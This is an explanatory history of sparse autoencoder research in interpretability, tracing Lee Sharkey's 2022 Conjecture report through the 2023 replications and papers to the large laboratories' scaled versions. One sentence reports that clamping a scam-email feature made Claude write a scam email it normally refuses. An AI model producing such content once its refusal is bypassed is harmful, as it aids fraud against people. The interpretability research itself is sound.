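# Lee Sharkey's influence on sparse autoencoder research in interpretability

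## The December 2022 report on recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Lee Sharkey researches mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. He was among the first to try sparse autoencoders on the neurons of a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each signal as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise. In December 2022 Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described early results in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Within two years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on large language models.

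### Features, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes an input in stages, and each stage computes a list of numbers called activations. A list of 256 activations is a point in a 256-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a dog's snout. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in this space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

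Interpretability would be much easier if every feature had its own neuron. Some features do, especially in image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, reports that this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so listing what each neuron responds to explains little.

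The superposition hypothesis offers a reason, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. A 256-dimensional space can hold only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, measuring along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it. If most features are absent from most inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a simple nonlinearity can remove the small interference that remains.

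Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. As the features became sparser, it began to represent the others too, using directions that were not perpendicular. A purely linear network never did this. The researchers said it was very unclear how far the finding applied to real networks. Polysemantic neurons aren't conclusive evidence of superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also produces neurons that respond to several features.

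### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

If superposition occurs, the standard tools for finding structure in high-dimensional data can't recover all of a layer's features. Principal-component analysis, factor analysis and conventional independent-component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they would find at most 1,000 directions in a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 features. Finding the rest requires an overcomplete dictionary, which is a list of more directions than there are dimensions.

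When there are more features than dimensions, different combinations of features can produce the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, made of one third of full red, is at the point (1/3, 0). A salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue is at the same point, because the three directions sum to zero and adding equal amounts of all three changes nothing. No method could tell the two colours apart from the point alone.

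Allowing at most two of the three colours at once rules out salmon, so (1/3, 0) can only be dark red. Every remaining colour has its own point. But the limit also rules out white, so the method works only on data that really are sparse.

How sparse the features must be depends on the guarantee one wants. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied networks with d dimensions and n features that are either on or off. They proved that a linear readout followed by a threshold can identify the active features with high probability when up to roughly d/log n are active at random, provided the feature directions are well spread. For a guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features, the number falls to around the square root of d.

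The colour example also assumes that the directions are known. In a trained network they aren't, so a method has to learn the directions and the amounts together from the activations. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which the data determine the features even when there are more features than dimensions. The conditions include near-perpendicular directions and a limit on how many features are active in each data point. Nobody can check such conditions directly in a language model, so Shi and colleagues warn that a wider dictionary supplies only candidate directions, which may not be the features the model uses.

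### What existed before 2022

The mathematics behind the report dates from the 1990s, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding, which represents each natural image as a combination of a few elements from an overcomplete set. Language researchers later adopted it. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues expanded 300-dimensional word embeddings to 3,000 dimensions and drove over 90% of the entries to zero with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They then showed human judges five words, four of which scored highly on the same dimension, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The judges were right 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with the sparse ones.

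In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues had already trained a sparse autoencoder on language data, using 1,000 hidden units and 300-dimensional word embeddings. They tried an L1 penalty but chose a pair of penalties that pushed each unit towards either 0 or 1, because L1 gave equally coherent dimensions only when it was strong enough to spoil the reconstruction.

Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) came closer still to the later work in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, which applied sparse coding inside a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They learned a single overcomplete dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT, an early language model from Google, and inspected the inputs on which each element was most active. One element responded to "left" as a verb of departure. In the lowest layer it also responded to other senses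 of the word, but by layer 4 its activation alone identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, level with a BERT model fine-tuned for tagging parts of speech. Their method found the coefficients for each activation by iterative optimisation, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one pass.

*Toy Models of Superposition* connected this tradition to polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find an overcomplete dictionary after training, or combine the two. They called finding the dictionary a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, though an enormous one for a large language model. Three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported on using sparse autoencoders to attempt it with little compute.

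### A test with known answers

Any such method is hard to check on a real network because nobody knows the true features. The Conjecture team therefore began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They used 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features. To make each data point, they switched on about five features, multiplied each by a random strength between 0 and 1, and added up the results.

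Real features don't occur independently or equally often, so the team simulated correlations and unequal frequencies. To correlate the features, they sampled a vector from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix and used the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function to convert each entry to a number between 0 and 1. To vary the frequencies, they made the resulting probabilities decay exponentially down the list of features. They then rescaled the probabilities to restore the average of five active features, and drew each feature as on or off with its own probability.

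The autoencoder has one hidden layer. Given a data point x, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M is a learned matrix, b a learned vector of offsets, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of c is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. The reconstruction is Dc, where D is another learned matrix. Each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

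L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σ |cⱼ|

with h the number of dimensions, J the number of latents and α the strength of the L1 penalty. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second makes activity costly, so that few latents are active on any one input; it also causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimation of the activations that remain. (Sharkey later regretted the division by J.) The team held every column of D at length 1. Without that constraint, training could make the activations tiny and the columns huge, and so escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

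The true features do not appear in this loss, so an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct the data well from a few directions that had little to do with the ones that generated it. Sharkey and his coauthors thought this quite possible, as did a couple of researchers they had asked. Sharkey's team later found a textbook proof that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations of known directions, as well as recent work by other researchers on autoencoders with similar constraints.

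To measure recovery they used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For each true feature F_g, one finds the most similar column of the learned dictionary, and then averages over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(Dⱼ, F_g)

Take three true features in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and suppose that the autoencoder has learned (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The similarities are:

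| True feature | Learned (1, 0) | Learned (0.6, 0.8) | Learned (−0.6, −0.8) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the best matches is 2.8/3, or about 0.93. The order of the learned directions doesn't affect this score, and it shouldn't, because an autoencoder may learn the right features in any order. But adding a hundred useless directions, or a hundred copies of the same one, could never lower the score. Sharkey and his coauthors knew about the redundant copies and wanted a better measure.

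### Results on the artificial data

The simple autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely with penalty strengths from about 0.03 to 0.3. Weaker penalties left too many latents active, and stronger ones left too few. Recovery stayed nearly complete with anywhere from one to eight times as many latents as true features, declining only slowly as the dictionary grew. Larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties, so one has to search for both settings together.

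Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also tried denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct data from noisy copies. These recovered the features too, but scored slightly lower and worked over a narrower range of settings, so the researchers kept the L1 version.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outside researchers later rebuilt the experiment and released their own code. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* plots feature recovery, dead latents and the agreement between dictionaries, and mentions replications by other people. The result is therefore well supported for artificial data.

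MMCS with the true features can't be measured on a real network. Reconstruction error can't replace it, because when the penalty was too weak, the error was low but recovery was poor. The report proposed three indirect signs of good settings.

The team counted a latent as dead if it had not activated during the last 500 training batches. Dead latents almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the set of true features, but they did appear once the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Among the runs with no dead latents, the one with the largest dictionary and the strongest penalty had 512 latents and a penalty of 0.177, well inside the good range.

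The losses also indicated where recovery was high. As the team raised the L1 coefficient, the reconstruction error stayed nearly flat and then jumped. The L1 term also plateaued before falling to zero, where no latent was active. Recovery was high where the two plateaus overlapped. This helped the team choose the coefficient, but they found it harder to identify the right dictionary size from the losses.

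The last and most appealing idea was to compare dictionaries with each other, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Two separately trained dictionaries of the correct size should both contain the true features, and so agree. If one is too large, it should still contain the true features, plus dead or duplicate latents that don't lower the MMCS. If both are too large, their dead latents should lower the agreement somewhat. A dictionary that is too small should learn blends of correlated features and so match no other dictionary. On the artificial data, agreement peaked about where predicted.

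That argument has a gap, because the test could recommend a dictionary that is too small. Sharkey and his coauthors acknowledged that an undersized dictionary might learn only the most common true features instead of blends. Each of its directions would then have a close match in a larger dictionary, so agreement would be high even though the smaller dictionary was missing features.

### Inconclusive results on a language model

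The team then trained SAEs on a tiny but real language model of their own, with six layers and 31 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. Information passes between its layers through a vector of 256 numbers, the residual stream. The autoencoders took their inputs from the MLPs, the blocks of neurons within each layer, which have 1,024 neurons each. If the artificial data were a fair model of real activations, all three signs should have looked similar to those in the artificial data.

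No dead latents appeared, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 latents. The losses dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and had a flat region near 32,000, but they lacked the peaks that had marked good settings before. The agreement between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4, so autoencoders of different sizes were often learning quite different directions from the same activations. This low agreement is the most worrying of the three results, because the method is supposed to find the features of a network.

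The absence of dead latents could mean that even 102,400 latents were too few, and that the model had over 100,000 features in superposition. The report put this at more than 400 features for each dimension of the residual stream, with "a very heavy pinch of salt", and Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all. The activations being decomposed came from 1,024 neurons, so the same estimate works out to about 100 features per neuron.

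The report gave several other explanations for the mismatch. The autoencoders might not have finished training. Real activations might contain noise, or a feature might occupy a spread of directions instead of a single one. The artificial features could have negative components, while MLP activations are mostly positive. The artificial data may also have been too easy, with only twice as many features as dimensions and too little variation in how often features occur.

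If the estimated ratio of features to dimensions was right, or too low, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models. Even for this small model, the team had to store about 15 million activation vectors per layer, some 8 gigabytes, and train autoencoders many times larger than the MLPs they were studying. Anyone who wanted to inspect a model repeatedly during training would incur the cost of extraction each time. The team thought the work was worth continuing for its scientific value, but said they found building models without superposition increasingly attractive.

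### The April 2023 update

At the end of April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge released a short follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*, as a set of slides. They made the artificial data harder by giving it eight times as many features as dimensions and making the features' frequencies follow a power law. They also switched to an easier language model, which still had six layers but had only 16 dimensions in its residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP.

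This time the plots for real and artificial data looked much more alike. The authors now suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier discrepancy. If so, the absence of dead latents in the first experiment is weak evidence of how many features that model had. They very tentatively estimated that the third layer of the new model had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. That is on the order of ten features per neuron, far below the ratios that had prompted the warning about cost, but the model is too small for this estimate to refute those ratios.

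The slides also contained the first look at what the latents responded to. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on commas after numbers, and another on Greek letters. In a random sample of 31, the authors marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. Some of the others also look mixed, such as one that was active on both the token "rational" and the concept of terrorism. So the method had produced many latents with a clear meaning from a real but very small language model. Checking whether they were clearer than the model's own neurons, or than random directions, was still a next step.

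## From the report to the two papers of 2023, and who credited whom

By the spring of 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had found little time for the project, as they admitted in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), which introduced their April slides. But by October, a group that Sharkey supervised and a larger one at Anthropic had each trained sparse autoencoders on language models and found the latents easier to interpret than neurons. The first group built directly on Conjecture's report, but it is harder to establish how much the report influenced Anthropic's work.

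### Replications in the summer of 2023

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs (who also publishes as Logan Smith) produced the public version of Conjecture's artificial-data experiment in June 2023, with Sharkey answering their questions. Adam Shai and Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had also replicated the experiment.

Two weeks later Cunningham and Riggs reported on real language models in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023). They reproduced all the core results of Conjecture's April update, using models whose residual stream had 32 dimensions instead of 16. They recovered many more features than the activations had dimensions, and these features closely matched ones in larger dictionaries. The replication fits Sharkey's suspicion that undertraining had caused the poor agreement between dictionaries in December 2022, although the new models were still tiny.

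Nobody had yet measured whether the latents were easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. Cunningham tried this in July 2023, in *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, on Pythia-70M, a public model with 70 million parameters from the research group EleutherAI. Cunningham used OpenAI's scoring method, in which GPT-4 reads fragments of text that strongly activate a latent and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in other fragments. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

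In an MLP layer, the latents scored higher than both the neurons and random directions. In the residual stream, they scored no higher on average than the stream's individual dimensions. Cunningham traced this to the choice of text fragments, half of which were chosen for high average activation and half at random. Some dimensions stay highly active throughout a passage full of numbers, so an explanation like "numeric values" can distinguish the two halves even if it doesn't help predict which tokens within a passage activate the dimension most. When Cunningham scored each half separately, the latents beat every alternative in both.

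### The Pythia experiments

In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) extended the scoring to all six layers of Pythia-70M and added experiments on the larger Pythia-410M. The other authors were Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey. Sharkey had by then moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper later appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the authors in a different order, so some readers know it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

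The group worked mainly on the residual stream, which is 512 numbers wide in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU. They compared the latents with the stream's individual dimensions, random directions, principal components and independent components, scoring 150 directions from each.

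The latents scored far higher in the early layers, but their lead then shrank. In layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 struggles with late features, which people can often explain best by their effect on the model's output, because GPT-4 was not shown that effect. Even in the early layers many scores were modest. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words beginning with it, and GPT-4 had described the one that scored −0.11 as responding to actions.

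High scores could also come from patterns in the text that the model never uses. The group therefore tested whether changing a few latents would change a specific behaviour. They chose indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should predict "Bob".

They first ran the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents' activations. They then ran it on the original sentence and, at each token, replaced the residual stream vector x with

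x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

where cⱼ is the activation of latent j on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ its activation on the altered one, and fⱼ its direction. The sum runs over only the latents they chose to edit. If those latents carry the name, the model should now predict "Vanessa". The researchers used an existing search algorithm to rank the latents by how much each edit helped. They measured success by the KL divergence, which is zero when the edited model's predictions exactly match those for the altered sentence.

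In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, reaching a given level of success took fewer and smaller edits to the latents than to principal components. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty did not show this advantage, so sparsity appears to be responsible for it. Editing enough principal components could reduce the divergence to zero, but editing latents could not, because the autoencoders did not capture everything in the activations.

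The autoencoder's reconstructions left out substantial information. When the group replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In their summary post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), they said they had not found all the features.

The group had more trouble with MLP layers. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable directions than neurons. They also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink to mark the best setting. They took this as some evidence against there being a single correct way to decompose the activations, an assumption that Conjecture's method of comparing dictionaries had relied on.

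### Anthropic's one-layer model

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a much smaller model and far more data. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons. Huben estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that it had about 200,000 parameters outside its word embeddings, compared with 19 million in Pythia-70M. The Anthropic team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096.

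They had also tried to build models without superposition, the alternative that Conjecture had found increasingly attractive, and given up. Even when they trained models so that neurons typically activated one at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example in which exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model is right whenever that feature appears and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

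That left finding a dictionary after training. The team tried several classic sparse coding methods but preferred autoencoders, because autoencoders can easily handle billions of data points and because the classic methods might be too powerful, recovering features from the activations that the network itself cannot extract.

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a mix of 162 latents and neurons on a scale that ran up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the latent or neuron responded to.

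The team studied a few latents in detail, and acknowledged choosing ones that were easy to analyse. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. No single neuron resembled it. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic. The autoencoder was trained only on the MLP's activations, not on their effect on the output, so these results are good evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

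Latents also recurred across models. The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each latent in the first with its closest counterpart in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the 4,096-latent reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

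Bigger dictionaries tended to divide a feature into narrower ones, which the team called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, including one for base64 that encodes readable text, and the next size up had many more. The team concluded that finding the correct number of features, to which Conjecture had devoted much of its report, may matter less than it had seemed.

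One of Anthropic's control experiments exposed a problem with automated scoring. When the team trained an autoencoder on a transformer whose weights had been randomly shuffled, its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, which is easy to explain but reveals little about what a network has learned. Jermyn's scores, by contrast, favoured the real model. The September paper relied heavily on automated scores and did not include this control, so its editing experiment is better evidence than its scores that the latents matter to the model.

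### What changed in the recipe

All three groups used one hidden layer, a ReLU, an L1 penalty and dictionary directions of length 1. They differed on most of the other choices:

| | December 2022 report | September 2023 paper | October 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1,024 MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) | 512 MLP neurons |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Shared | Separate |
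| Learned offsets | Encoder only | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| L1 penalty | Divided by dictionary size | Not divided | Not divided |
| Activation vectors | About 15 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead latents | Counted, as a guide to dictionary size | Left alone | Reset during training |

The biggest change was the amount of data. Anthropic used over 500 times as many activation vectors as Conjecture, on a layer half as wide. Anthropic's team found that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret.

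Anthropic also tried to recover the capacity wasted on dead latents. At four points in training, the team looked for latents that had not activated for 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The September group planned something similar for its MLP dictionaries.

Cunningham's group shared weights between the encoder and decoder to save memory and to make each latent's direction unambiguous. Anthropic's team found that separate weights helped the autoencoder distinguish similar features, because the encoder directions could then point further apart. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, reproduced Anthropic's core results on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Conjecture's original design also used separate weights, so in this respect it was closer to Anthropic's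 than to that of Cunningham's group, which Sharkey supervised.

### What each group said it owed

Cunningham and colleagues write that their method builds on Conjecture's research, which "motivated this work". Sharkey also supervised the project, so there is little doubt that it grew out of that research.

Bricken and colleagues are generous but more reserved. They call their autoencoder "similar to" that of Sharkey's team, and describe the reports leading up to the September paper as an independent and parallel response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's 2022 study. In their related-work section, they write that Sharkey and coauthors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches. They credit Sharkey's team with seeing which approach to concentrate on, but do not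 say that Anthropic got the idea from them.

The same passage mistakenly describes Conjecture's language model as a one-layer transformer. The models in both the December report and the April update had six layers, and the autoencoder was the network with a single hidden layer.

Three days after Anthropic's paper came out, Huben gave Sharkey, Braun and Millidge more credit than Anthropic had. In *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben wrote that both teams "follow the lead" of the three, but added that it was unclear how directly their post had inspired Anthropic. Later authors often cite the works together. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), for example, lists the Conjecture report in its introduction, between *Toy Models of Superposition* and the two papers of 2023.

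Conjecture thanked Bricken for comments on the December 2022 report, and Bricken later replicated its result on artificial data. According to the list of contributions in Anthropic's paper, Bricken was the first there to implement sparse autoencoders, and he argued for using them. The list gives no dates, so it doesn't show whether he started this work before or after reading Conjecture's report. Bricken also influenced Conjecture, which had tested denoising autoencoders after a 2022 paper by him and others found that they learn sparse features.

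Other evidence suggests Anthropic would have arrived at the method anyway. *Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed dictionary learning three months before Conjecture's report. When the report came out, an Anthropic researcher replied that the company was already training autoencoders to find sparse codes for activations, but had not looked at dead latents, the plateaus in the losses or comparisons with larger dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, published before Cunningham and Riggs's first replication, included a note by Bricken and six colleagues on attacking superposition with dictionary learning.

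The report therefore probably did not give Anthropic the idea of using autoencoders, but it could have made the simplest version look more promising and suggested ways to check it. The two projects can fairly be described as independent at the start, but by the autumn the groups were reading each other's work. Anthropic's paper thanks Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Aidan Ewart for comments, and theirs thanks Jermyn.

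### Sharkey's estimate and regrets

After both papers had appeared, Sharkey reviewed Conjecture's report and estimated that it had probably given this line of research "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress". Sharkey did not explain either figure, but was "reasonably happy" with the outcome and called it a win. The lower end is easy to believe given Anthropic's own work. The upper end would be plausible only if the report changed what Anthropic did or the September paper sped up other people's research.

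Sharkey also used the review to defend Conjecture's then policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which Sharkey thought had been unduly criticized. Two teams had used the results to explore complementary directions in parallel, and such benefits can take a long time to show. The September paper supports this argument well, since it started from an unfinished report and came out nine months later. Anthropic's paper supports it less, since the company was already working on autoencoders.

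The report's speed also had drawbacks. Sharkey called it "pretty silly" to have divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, J. The division was meant to keep the penalty per latent roughly constant as dictionaries grew. But it made the penalty on one unit of activation α/J, which at the same α was 200 times smaller for an autoencoder with 102,400 latents than for one with 512. If the number of true features is fixed, a larger dictionary needs more pressure towards sparsity. The division made good settings harder to find and helps explain why Conjecture's larger dictionaries had needed larger values of α. A reader had suspected a problem of this kind when the report came out, and Sharkey had defended the choice as practical. Sharkey recalled that Riggs identified the problem while working on the September paper.

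Sharkey's other main regret was the estimate of over 100,000 features. Sharkey had the impression that many people read too much into the figure and its implications for cost, despite the report's caveats. Leaving out the figure, or all of the language-model results, could have prevented this.

Anthropic's team had reached a similar view of the cost through different reasoning. They calculated that, for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. Having ruled out models without superposition, they regarded scaling as an engineering problem of the kind that large AI companies are good at solving.

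## What the large laboratories kept and replaced when they scaled the method

Within ten months of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained sparse autoencoders on large language models. All three kept the single hidden layer and the large dictionary. Anthropic also kept the L1 penalty, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced it, partly because it shrinks feature activations.

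### Shrinkage and the first repairs

Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent, for a feature whose true strength is 2. If x is the activation that the latent learns and the L1 coefficient is 1, training minimises

(x − 2)² + |x|

The first term alone is minimized at x = 2. With the penalty, the slope of the loss for positive x is 2(x − 2) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 at the true strength, x = 2. Training therefore settles on an activation a quarter too small, even though the latent could represent the feature perfectly.

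Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked out the general case in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. Wright did the research as one of Sharkey's students in a mentoring programme. For a feature of strength g and an L1 coefficient c, the learned activation is g − c/2, or zero if g is smaller than c/2. (If the reconstruction error is averaged over d dimensions, c/2 becomes cd/2.) Because the penalty subtracts a constant amount, weak features lose the largest share of their activation. With c = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its activation, one of strength 0.6 loses 83%, and one of strength 0.4 loses all of it.

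The effect was large in practice. In every layer of Pythia-70M but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activation vectors. To repair a trained autoencoder, Wright and Sharkey froze its encoder, gave each latent a multiplier, and trained a little longer without the penalty. In the example, a multiplier of 4/3 turns 1.5 back into 2. Multipliers alone cut the reconstruction error by 6% and the increase in the language model's perplexity by 16%. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. Weaker features needed larger corrections, as expected from the formula, but so did more frequent features, which doesn't follow from it.

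A multiplier can't fully undo a subtraction. If the penalty lowers a feature's strengths from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3.5, multiplying by 4/3 restores the first to 2 but raises the second to about 4.7. The penalty might also have led the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which adjusting the strengths couldn't fix.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to prevent the problem during training by splitting the encoder's work in two. A gate determines whether a latent is active, and a separate calculation sets its strength. Both use the same direction, but with their own scales and offsets. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so in the example the strength minimises (x − 2)² alone and comes out at 2.

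An on–off gate provides no gradient for training, so the team applied the penalty to the gate's values before the on–off step. They also trained those values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step then took up to 50% more compute, so for a fair comparison they gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents. The gated autoencoders still did better on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Raters who judged 342 latents without knowing their origin found those from gated autoencoders slightly more interpretable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

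The team also tested how much of the gain came from correcting shrinkage. They took a trained standard autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the standard and gated autoencoders. Most of the benefit of gating must therefore have come from better directions, which limits what any repair after training can achieve.

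### Anthropic and Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic showed that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

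The recipe stayed close to Anthropic's 2023 version, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The team dropped the requirement that every dictionary direction have length 1 and instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. This also prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions to compensate. They chose the dictionary size and training time using scaling laws extrapolated from smaller runs, in which the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute.

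Some latents were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When the team raised a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

Dead latents became a serious problem. They made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. The December 2022 report had raised this possibility on far weaker evidence. Templeton and colleagues also believed that shrinkage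 significantly harmed their autoencoders. They had tried a penalty based on the tanh function instead, but it made the features less interpretable for reasons they did not understand.

Templeton and colleagues traced the surge of interest in the method mainly to two papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Cunningham and colleagues. They also mentioned that Tamkin and colleagues got similar results with features that are either on or off. In their history of dictionary learning, they do not mention the December 2022 report, but they list Wright and Sharkey's fix among the responses to shrinkage.

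Hoagy Cunningham, who had worked on the project Sharkey supervised, co-wrote Anthropic's paper, but this doesn't show that the project shaped the paper's design. For example, Anthropic had moved from MLP neurons to the residual stream, where Cunningham's group had mainly worked. Templeton and colleagues gave other reasons for the move: the residual stream is smaller and so takes less compute to study, and they expected features spread across several layers to be less of a problem there.

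### OpenAI and GPT-4

A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model.

They replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, an activation function that Makhzani and Frey had used in autoencoders in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error. In the worked example, this means minimising (x − 2)² for a latent in the top k, which gives an activation of 2. Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly, whereas Conjecture's team had to search for a suitable penalty and dictionary size together.

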